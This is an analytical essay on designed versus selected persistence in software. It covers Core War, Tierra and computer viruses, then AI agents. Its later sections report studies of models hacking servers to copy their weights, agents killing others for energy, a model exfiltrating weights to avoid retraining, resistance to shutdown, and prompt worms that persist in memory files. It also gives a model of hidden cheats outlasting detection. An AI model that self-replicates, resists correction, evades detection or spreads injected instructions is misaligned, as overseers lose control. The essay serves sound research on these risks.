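Ray worried that programs could become hard to remove without anyone planning it. A programmer can also make a program hard to remove on purpose, and the finished code may not show which happened.

Designed persistence comes from features that an author added to help a program survive, while selected persistence comes from features that spread because variants with them survived more often. Suppose two programs each keep a spare copy of themselves in a second folder, so a user who deletes one copy usually misses the other. Alice wrote one of the programs and added the spare to defeat deletion, so its persistence is designed. The other program had no spare until a copying error made one of its descendants save itself twice. That descendant's offspring survived deletion more often, and eventually only they remained, so their persistence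 is selected.

### Three tests

Three questions help to separate the two kinds:

- Spread: did the feature become common because variants with it survived more often?
- Departure: would the feature go on adapting if its author left and everything else kept running?
- Specification: did the author specify the feature itself, or only the contest that rewarded it?

The answers can differ for the same feature. Alice specified her program's spare copy, but if rival programs without one die out, the feature will also have spread through survival. It is then both designed and selected, because specification concerns its origin and spread concerns why it is common now. Departure concerns the future, so it matters most to anyone trying to remove the program.

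### Functions that come from history

The spread test resembles a philosophical theory of function. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* applies this idea to evolution, defining a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) gives the example of zebras' stripes, which some biologists think evolved because they deter biting flies. If those biologists are right, deterring flies is the stripes' function. Stripes also entertain people on safari, but that isn't their function because it doesn't explain why zebras have them.

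*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) describes two ways a thing can acquire a function, which correspond closely to selected and designed persistence. The thing may be a copy of earlier things that did a job, and exist partly because they did it. Or its function may come from whatever produced it, as a can opener's function comes from its maker's purpose. A defective can opener is still for opening cans, even if it has never opened one. Similarly, the 1988 worm's one-in-seven rule was for defeating fake immunity, although it is best known for overloading computers.

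A lucky accident can also acquire a function. When damage to a copy of the CIH virus first hid it from scanners, the damage had no function in Millikan's sense. The copy's descendants inherited the damage, and if they existed partly because scanners had missed their ancestors, the damage had acquired the function of hiding the virus from scanners.

Buller points out that Millikan explicitly requires selection over alternatives, while Neander does not always state this requirement. It is useful here because a feature that every copy shares cannot have spread at the expense of copies without it.

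Brains Blog's *Rethinking Functions* describes a rival account, in which a trait's function is its regular contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. If programs counted as organisms, both spare copies in the example would have the same function, however they arose. The account therefore cannot distinguish designed from selected persistence, though it may be a reasonable way to describe what a feature does now.

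### The accidental double

A standard objection to the historical theories uses the imaginary case of Swampman, which *What Really Lives in the Swamp* discusses. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The copy's heart would pump as well as Davidson's, but nothing selected or designed that heart, so on Millikan's theory it has no function. Many people find this conclusion absurd.

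Millikan compares the heart of an accidental human double to fool's gold, which can look like gold but has a different chemical make-up. In the same way, the ability to pump is a reliable sign that a heart has a function, but the function comes from the heart's history. Millikan adds that nothing nearly as complicated as a human double has ever come together by accident.

The problem is more realistic for short programs. The bred warrior h1_3 has only four instructions, and a player could have written the same four by hand. The two warriors would fight identically and last equally long on a hill. Knowing a program's history doesn't help predict how its code will behave if the code is already available, but it does help predict what comes next. If players learned to beat the bred warrior, its evolver could keep producing new versions overnight, while the handwritten one would stay the same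 until its author thought of an improvement.

### Rocks, hills and neglected machines

Some things outlast others without acquiring a function. On a beach, hard rocks last longer than soft ones, but nobody would say that a rock's hardness is for resisting waves. This is a problem for Garson's view that a trait can acquire a function by lasting longer than its rivals, even if nothing reproduces. Connections between brain cells, for example, don't reproduce, but some survive while others disappear.

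Garson's first answer was that selection requires a population, meaning a group whose members affect one another's chances of survival. Scattered rocks don't affect one another, but Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile grind together. Garson therefore proposed counting the pairs of members that affect each other and dividing by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 pairs touch, which gives a score of 0.4. On a Core War hill with 20 residents, all 190 pairs have fought, so the score is 1.

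Critics then suggested putting the rocks in a tumbler, where they would all hit one another. In a later paper, Garson added that the members of a population must affect one another through their use of a common resource. Rocks in a tumbler share no such resource, whereas warriors compete for a limited number of places on a hill. A type of warrior can become common there because its members stay while others leave, so its persistence may be both designed and selected. Players designed the stone/imp, for example, and the ones that worked stayed on the hill.

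Lewontin's idea of selection is broader. Garson recalls that Lewontin counted it as natural selection when two strains of bacteria multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Two viruses that face the same scanner on separate machines are similar. Lewontin's version is more useful for studying persistence because the virus that is harder to detect will become a larger share of the total whether or not the two compete.

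Identical copies of a worm last longer on neglected machines than on well-kept ones. The difference comes from the machines and not the worm's code, so it counts as neither designed nor selected persistence.

### The tests applied

Morris's Darwin program needs two rows in this table, because Morris designed its search method but not the offsets that became common during a game:

| Feature | Did it spread through survival? | Would it adapt without its author? | What did the author specify? | Kind of persistence |
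|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell of McIlroy's 15-cell creature | No, the creature could not reproduce | No | The shell | Designed |
| Search method of Morris's Darwin program | Yes, within a game | No | The method | Designed, then also selected |
| Offsets used by that program | Yes | Yes, until the game ended | How to try offsets, but not which would last | Selected |
| One-in-seven rule of the 1988 worm | No, every copy had it | No | The rule | Designed |
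| Polymorphic engine | Perhaps, if scanners removed more of the viruses without one | No, it makes new disguises but doesn't improve | The engine, but not each disguise | Designed |
| White Noise's code | Yes, during breeding | Only inside the evolver | The contest | Selected |
| Digital Red Queen warrior's code | Yes, during breeding | Only while breeding continued | The contest | Selected from informed guesses |

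According to the letter from Bell Laboratories, games lasted less than a minute, so the players had no time to help their programs. Morris's program therefore changed by selection during a game and by design between games.

White Noise shows that a program's persistence can come from selection even if its code never departs from the version entered on the hill. Corno and colleagues bred the program before entering it, and its code then stayed the same throughout its nine months as champion. The selection that made it tough had already taken place during breeding.

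### Authors who test and models that guess

A virus author who tests several drafts against a scanner is both designing and selecting, because the drafts compete to be the one released. Garson describes a similar competition in newborn rats, where several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre at birth but only one is still connected two weeks later.

How much of a virus's disguise its writer specified depends on how much the writer understood about the scanner. A writer who knows what the scanner recognises and rewrites that part has designed the disguise, while one who makes many arbitrary changes and keeps whichever version goes undetected has specified little more than the test. Either way, the virus stops adapting when the writer stops working on it, unless it produces heritable variation of its own.

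The language model in Digital Red Queen falls between these two authors. Kumar and colleagues gave it a manual but no battle results, so its changes were informed guesses.

Good guesses make selection faster but don't replace it. Suppose one in 1,000 random changes improves a warrior, compared with one in 20 of the model's changes. If battles weed out the failures, finding ten improvements one after another would take about 10,000 random changes or 200 of the model's. Without battles, the model's first ten changes would all have to be improvements, and the chance of that is about one in 10 trillion.

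Some of the tactics may still have come from people. The model's instructions included several well-known Redcode programs, and the runs with many rounds started from human-written warriors. One bred warrior is called Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, a name that combines terms for two tactics players had used for decades. A person could have designed a tactic that later reached the model as text and then spread again because warriors using it won.

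### Is selected code harder to read?

Designed code may contain clues to its purpose, and sometimes a researcher can ask its author. *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995) describes how a researcher in Iceland guessed that some puzzling characters in the DenZuk virus were an amateur radio call sign, and traced it to an operator in Indonesia who admitted writing the virus. The people who bred White Noise can explain how they scored it, but they would have to study the code like anyone else to find out what a particular instruction does.

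Bred warriors also tend to carry useless instructions, which make the important ones harder to find. However, some virus writers add useless code deliberately to confuse researchers. In Digital Red Queen, the language model adds comments to explain the warriors' code, but Kumar and colleagues warn that these may be wrong.

Kumar and colleagues partly predicted a bred warrior's generality from its code alone. They used a text-analysis model to turn each warrior's code into a list of numbers, then fitted a simple formula to predict its generality against human-written opponents. The better of two versions accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in a test. Related warriors often have similar code and similar results, so some of the formula's accuracy may come from relatedness among the warriors.

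The formula does not explain how a warrior wins, and the test included only bred warriors, so the test cannot show whether bred code is harder to understand than hand-written code. The other evidence is individual examples, some of which suggest that bred code is harder to understand and some that it is not.

### Does it work only in its own contest?

Selection favours anything that wins the contest, including tricks that are useless elsewhere. Digital Red Queen's specialists, for example, did poorly against most warriors outside their training. Kumar and colleagues had to adapt their simulator to handle loopholes that the model's warriors exploited, such as numbers that grew extremely large. A warrior that depends on a loophole in one simulator may fail in another with the same official rules.

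Designed features can depend just as heavily on particular conditions. McIlroy's creature stopped being immortal when the players lowered the limit on protected cells, and the original Dwarf destroys itself in a core of 8,192 cells. But White Noise beat more than 70 new challengers whose authors could read its code.

The variety of opponents a program faces may matter more than whether a person or an evolver produced it. In Digital Red Queen, evolved programs became more general over successive rounds, which is direct evidence that changing the contest can make evolved code less specialised. However, this is only one study, and it did not put human authors through the same series of contests.

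### Do the same features keep appearing?

If a contest strongly favours one solution, separate runs should tend to find it. The main evidence again comes from Digital Red Queen, where champions from 96 runs became slightly more alike in their battle results but not in their code. All the runs used the same language model, and its biases could have made the warriors similar from the first round, but they do not easily explain why the similarity increased.

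Coreworld's runs diverged instead, ending with very different mixtures of instructions. Nobody scored its programs, so perhaps there was less pressure towards a common solution.

Tierra lets us compare selection with design. Ray started it with an 80-instruction program. Soon there were 45-instruction parasites, which used larger programs' code to copy themselves. Some of the larger programs became immune by no longer registering their position in memory, so the parasites couldn't find them. Dibbell points out that virus writers had already used both techniques, parasitism and stealth.

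People also arrive at the same design independently, as Skrenta and the two programmers in Brescia did with their viruses for Apple disks. A trick that keeps appearing probably solves a common problem, but its recurrence doesn't show whether a person designed it or selection produced it.

### Products of culture or a source of mutations?

Dibbell argues that viruses are "products not of nature but of culture", because people make them deliberately. One of his examples is a New York virus writer known as Hellraiser, who had painted graffiti as a teenager and saw viruses as a way to spread a name around the world. Hellraiser's first virus was the Jerusalem virus with a few characters replaced by the tag "SKISM-1".

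On the opposite view, people are merely a source of variation in code. Hellraiser altered Jerusalem much as a copying error alters a gene, and the computers and scanners the new version encountered determined whether it lasted. This case fits that view fairly well, because Hellraiser changed the text to gain recognition, and any effect on the virus's survival would have been accidental.

Many other features make sense only as products of culture. Every 5 January, the Joshi virus made users type "Happy Birthday Joshi" before they could go on working. This drew attention to the virus and did nothing obvious to help it survive, so only its author's intentions can explain it. Authors also shared code on bulletin boards devoted to viruses, which grew in number from a handful to perhaps 200 by 1995. A routine could spread there because other authors admired it, even if it had never lasted long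 on anyone's computer.

The claim that people are "merely" a source of variation is also too strong, because virus writers can study a scanner and plan several changes together. Random errors would hardly ever produce anything as complicated as a polymorphic engine.

But culture explains where a virus's features come from better than it explains how long the virus lasts. Hellraiser admired viruses because they seemed to last longer than graffiti, which fades or gets painted over. Every virus author could hope for that, yet many viruses vanished within two months. Jerusalem, whose author nobody had identified, was still among the most commonly reported viruses in 1995.

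Mark Ludwig, a physicist who studied viruses independently, tried to reduce people's role. In a 1993 book, he presented an engine that let surviving copies pass on the disguises that had escaped detection. Ludwig designed how the disguises were inherited, but they could then go on adapting without him, so the engine differs on departure from the ordinary polymorphic engine in the table. Dibbell reports that it easily beat existing scanners in Ludwig's own experiments, but gives no example of it adapting on other people's computers.

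Dibbell called the earlier history of viruses "hacker-driven pseudo-evolution". The phrase fits those viruses better than Tierra, where nobody planned the parasites.

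## Could software agents be bred to persist?

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, to carry out a task. In tests, some agents have copied themselves to other computers, and some simulated agents have killed others for their energy. The idea that agents are evolving to survive combines three claims: that they can copy themselves, that they act to survive, and that selection made them do so. The evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the third.

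### What an agent's copies inherit

An agent has several parts, and each changes in its own way:

| Part | What changes it | Who keeps or removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Training | The developer, or anyone who has downloaded the weights |
| Prompt, the written instructions | Rewriting by people or models | Developers and users |
| Memory files | Notes the agent makes as it works | The user, or the agent itself |
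| Harness, the code that carries out the model's commands | Programmers, or agents that edit code | Developers and users |

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes agents that revise their own prompts, strategies, memory and sometimes weights, but notes that most such self-improvement soon levels off.

Variation is much easier for agents than for ordinary viruses, because a reworded prompt usually still works. Inheritance depends on which parts of the agent somebody copies. Suppose an agent has noted in its memory files that its user deletes idle programs, and now reports some activity every hour. A copy will have the same habit if it includes those files, but not if it starts with an empty memory. Morris's program in Darwin passed on its offsets in a similar way.

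Lewontin's remaining condition is that the differences affect how long agents last or how often they multiply. For most agents, both depend on people, who make the copies and decide which to keep.

### Tests of self-copying

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, divides self-copying into obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing them on new machines and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. This is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. RepliBench also tested the tasks separately, and a model that completes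 each of four steps half the time would complete all four in a row only about 6 per cent of the time.

Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the whole copying process, and the model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70 per cent of the time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts this result as weak evidence that models can replicate on their own and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues gave the model direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to obtain one itself.

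Air and colleagues removed this advantage. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model there and get it to answer requests. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
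| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Less than a year separates the older and newer versions of Claude and GPT in the table. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, however, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. The Qwen models did copy their own weights.

In a further test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then ended the test.

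Every copy had the same weights and the same prompt. Across the experiments, agents varied in how they transferred the files and set up the new machine, but each agent made these choices afresh, just as a polymorphic virus generates a new disguise for each copy. Even in a much longer chain, selection would have had little inherited variation to act on.

The targets were also easy, because each server had one simple flaw and no further defences, and the agent already knew its address. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable processors would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. When Qwen3.5-122B itself had to start the next attack from each new copy, it succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy would need an average of 16 attempts to leave one successor, and the lineage would shrink if defenders usually removed copies before then.

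*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports the newest experiments, which the AI company Anthropic ran on cheaper devices such as Android TV boxes. A small model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Only GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, in simplified tests that left out some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the model in control ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication.

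Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The copies of a program that spread this way might take days to double, but there would be no central point that anyone could shut off. If the number of copies doubled every three days, owners would have to remove about a fifth of them each day to hold the number steady.

All this concerns what agents can do when told to. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks performance on simplified self-copying tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Air and colleagues say that success in these tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-copying.

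### Survival behaviour in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested whether agents try to survive without being told to. They placed the agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used two units of energy and staying still used one, while food supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, kill others to take theirs, or use 150 units to produce offspring. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive or reproduce.

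With plenty of food and no fighting allowed, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced and their population grew exponentially for 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In another experiment, they told a single agent to fetch treasure but warned that the way led through poison that would soon kill it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked the other agent or followed the instruction to go for the treasure:

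| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was in a game | Went for the treasure despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that all the models showed some form of survival-oriented behaviour. But a general drive to survive should affect behaviour in both the energy-shortage and poison experiments, and the models did not behave consistently across the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials yet always headed into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but when energy ran short it never attacked and shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. GPT-4o-mini followed the treasure instruction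 only half the time even when the path was safe, so its low score with poison is weak evidence that it was trying to survive.

The samples were also small. The percentages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o attacked five times out of six with the ordinary prompt and once out of six when told it was in a game. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

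### Training text and task goals

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival behaviour from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. Selection would then have contributed only indirectly, by shaping the people who wrote the text. The experiments give no evidence that selection among agents produced the behaviour. All the agents in a population ran on the same model with the same rules, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no inherited differences that could have made later generations better at surviving.

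The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a similar explanation for apparent deception in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, arguing that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will continue the story as such stories usually go. This could also explain why one sentence about a game might change GPT-4o's behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami instead read the change as a sign that the model had really been trying to survive.

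An agent may also protect itself because it must survive to finish a task. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." An agent might avoid the poison because it expects to die before it can deliver the treasure. Even the models that always followed the instruction moved only about 7 steps north through the poison, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they may have died on the way. Researchers could test this more clearly by counting the task as complete even if the agent died, then checking whether it still avoided the poison.

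Air and colleagues summarise two other studies in which goals may explain the behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. It may have been protecting its values rather than its existence. Zhang and colleagues (2025) put agents under operational pressure while they controlled a group of computers. More than half of the models tried to replicate, but starting more copies is also an ordinary way to keep a busy service running.

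*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down some of the services an agent has started. The agent's job again gives it a reason to start more. Tests of whether models resist shutdown have produced mixed results. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), most of the results for twelve models in a study by Schlatter and colleagues are evidence against widespread resistance.

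### Natural selection or breeding?

The case for the third claim is mainly theoretical. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions: AI systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and some designs spread more widely than others. Hendrycks then imagines two systems, one easy to switch off and one so tied to daily operations that switching it off would disrupt them. People will tend to remove the first and keep the second, whether or not either system wants to survive. Over time, more of the systems in use will be hard to remove.

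In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the three conditions, but say the conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has often produced gentle, obedient animals because breeders wanted them. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to release and which to drop, so the systems are domesticated, like dogs. They would become feral if they began copying themselves without human control. Domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI for attack, as people have bred dogs to fight.

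Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. A developer who would prefer a safer system may still choose a more competitive one for fear of losing customers, so Hendrycks sees little point in separating human choice from natural selection. Boudry answers that developers are still breeders, even if there are many of them with different aims. Because they will breed AI in different directions, one selfish kind may even be less likely to take over.

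The reply is a stronger objection to the idea that AI systems will become aggressive than to the example of the two systems. Customers might keep whichever agent is hardest to replace, even though they specified only that it be useful. Under the specification test, the difficulty of removal would then have come from selection. But companies also keep old accounting software because it is hard to replace, and that software does nothing to protect itself. Hendrycks offers the example of the two systems as a possibility, not as evidence that agents have already changed in this way.

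*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's. It contrasts "breeder" scenarios, where people set the goals and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, is a disputed case. Müller and colleagues think it moves closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that standard coding tests, chosen by people, largely determine which agents leave offspring, as in an ordinary evolver.

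### What different removal policies favour

Breeders can get something they did not want if they select for the wrong thing. Imagine a company with three kinds of agent: honest ones, open cheats and hidden cheats. Cheats finish more work, so the company makes 120 copies of every 100 cheats that survive a round, but only replaces the honest agents one for one. Before copying, it deletes the cheats it detects, which are 90 per cent of the open ones and 10 per cent of the hidden ones. From 100 agents of each kind, the next round will have:

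- 100 honest agents
- 12 open cheats
- 108 hidden cheats

The company has almost eliminated the cheating it can see, while hidden cheating has grown by 8 per cent. If there were one hidden cheat for every 100 honest agents at the start, the two would be equally common after about 60 rounds. This happens only because cheats get extra copies. Without those copies, honest agents would outlast both kinds of cheat. Even with them, hidden cheats would decline if the company caught more than one in six.

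The company could instead select for agents that accept correction. At unpredictable moments, it would tell each agent to stop, undo its work or do the task differently, and copy only those that complied. An agent could no longer be copied just because it went unnoticed, since the company would have to see it comply. If agents differed in how readily they accepted correction, and their copies inherited the difference, compliant agents would become more common.

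This policy can also fail if an agent complies only when it recognises a test. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that tests of complex AI systems can examine only behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. An agent that refuses correction one time in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. Over a million uses, it would refuse about 100 times.

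Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection would produce deceptive agents in practice. An agent that hides selfish aims must already have them, so its deception cannot explain where they came from. For selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers effectively selecting against it. In the example of the cheats, no agent needs selfish aims, but the company must leave its detector unchanged for 60 rounds. Boudry says real developers respond to bad behaviour by retraining their models. Retraining differs from deleting agents, but it also depends on developers noticing what went wrong.

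### Prompts that spread between agents

An agent's instructions can spread without the rest of the agent. A language model may follow instructions contained in a message it was given as data, so a message that tells the model to pass it on can spread like a virus. In 2024, researchers demonstrated this with Morris II, a prompt that spread between applications built on language models. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that a later study, Prompt Infection, showed that instructions could pass directly from one model to another. It also reports that its own worm spread between different agent platforms without anyone clicking on anything.

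Such a prompt can also outlast the conversation that brought it. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes experiments in which agents saved the instructions in a file that they loaded at the start of every session, then sent the instructions to other agents. Restarting an infected agent did not remove the infection, because the file was still there. Similarly, people who removed PlugX from their computers but not from their flash drives could be infected again.

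In one version of the AgentWorm experiments, agents reworded the message before sending it. A search for the exact original text would miss these copies, but the meaning also deteriorated from copy to copy, which limited how far the message could travel. If each infected agent reaches three others and 40 per cent of the reworded messages still work, each infection causes an average of 1.2 more and the message spreads. If only 30 per cent work, the average falls to 0.9 and the message dies out.

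Rewording also brings these prompts closer than most computer viruses to meeting the three conditions for selection. Each agent starts from the wording it received, so a phrase that escapes removal can pass to later copies, though it may not last because the next agent can reword it. To show that selection had improved such a prompt, researchers would need to release early and late versions under the same conditions and find that the later ones survived removal more often. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

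### If agents copied themselves without permission

Boudry doubts that current agents are close to evolving on their own, but thinks that self-copying AI will probably get loose at some point, by accident or through malice. Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect attempts to remove it would favour the variants best at escaping. As with viruses, this would happen only if copies differed in ways they could pass on. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently.

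The first feral agents would also start with the traits their developers gave them. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Agents bred to accept correction might keep doing so for a while, unless copies that ignored it lasted longer.

Müller and colleagues say that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but that it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. They want regulators to act before there is proof of danger. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. They propose assessing the whole agent system, not just the model. For the agents that Air and colleagues tested, such an assessment would find working copies but little inherited variation.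 The result could differ for an agent that used the same model but also passed its memory files to its copies.
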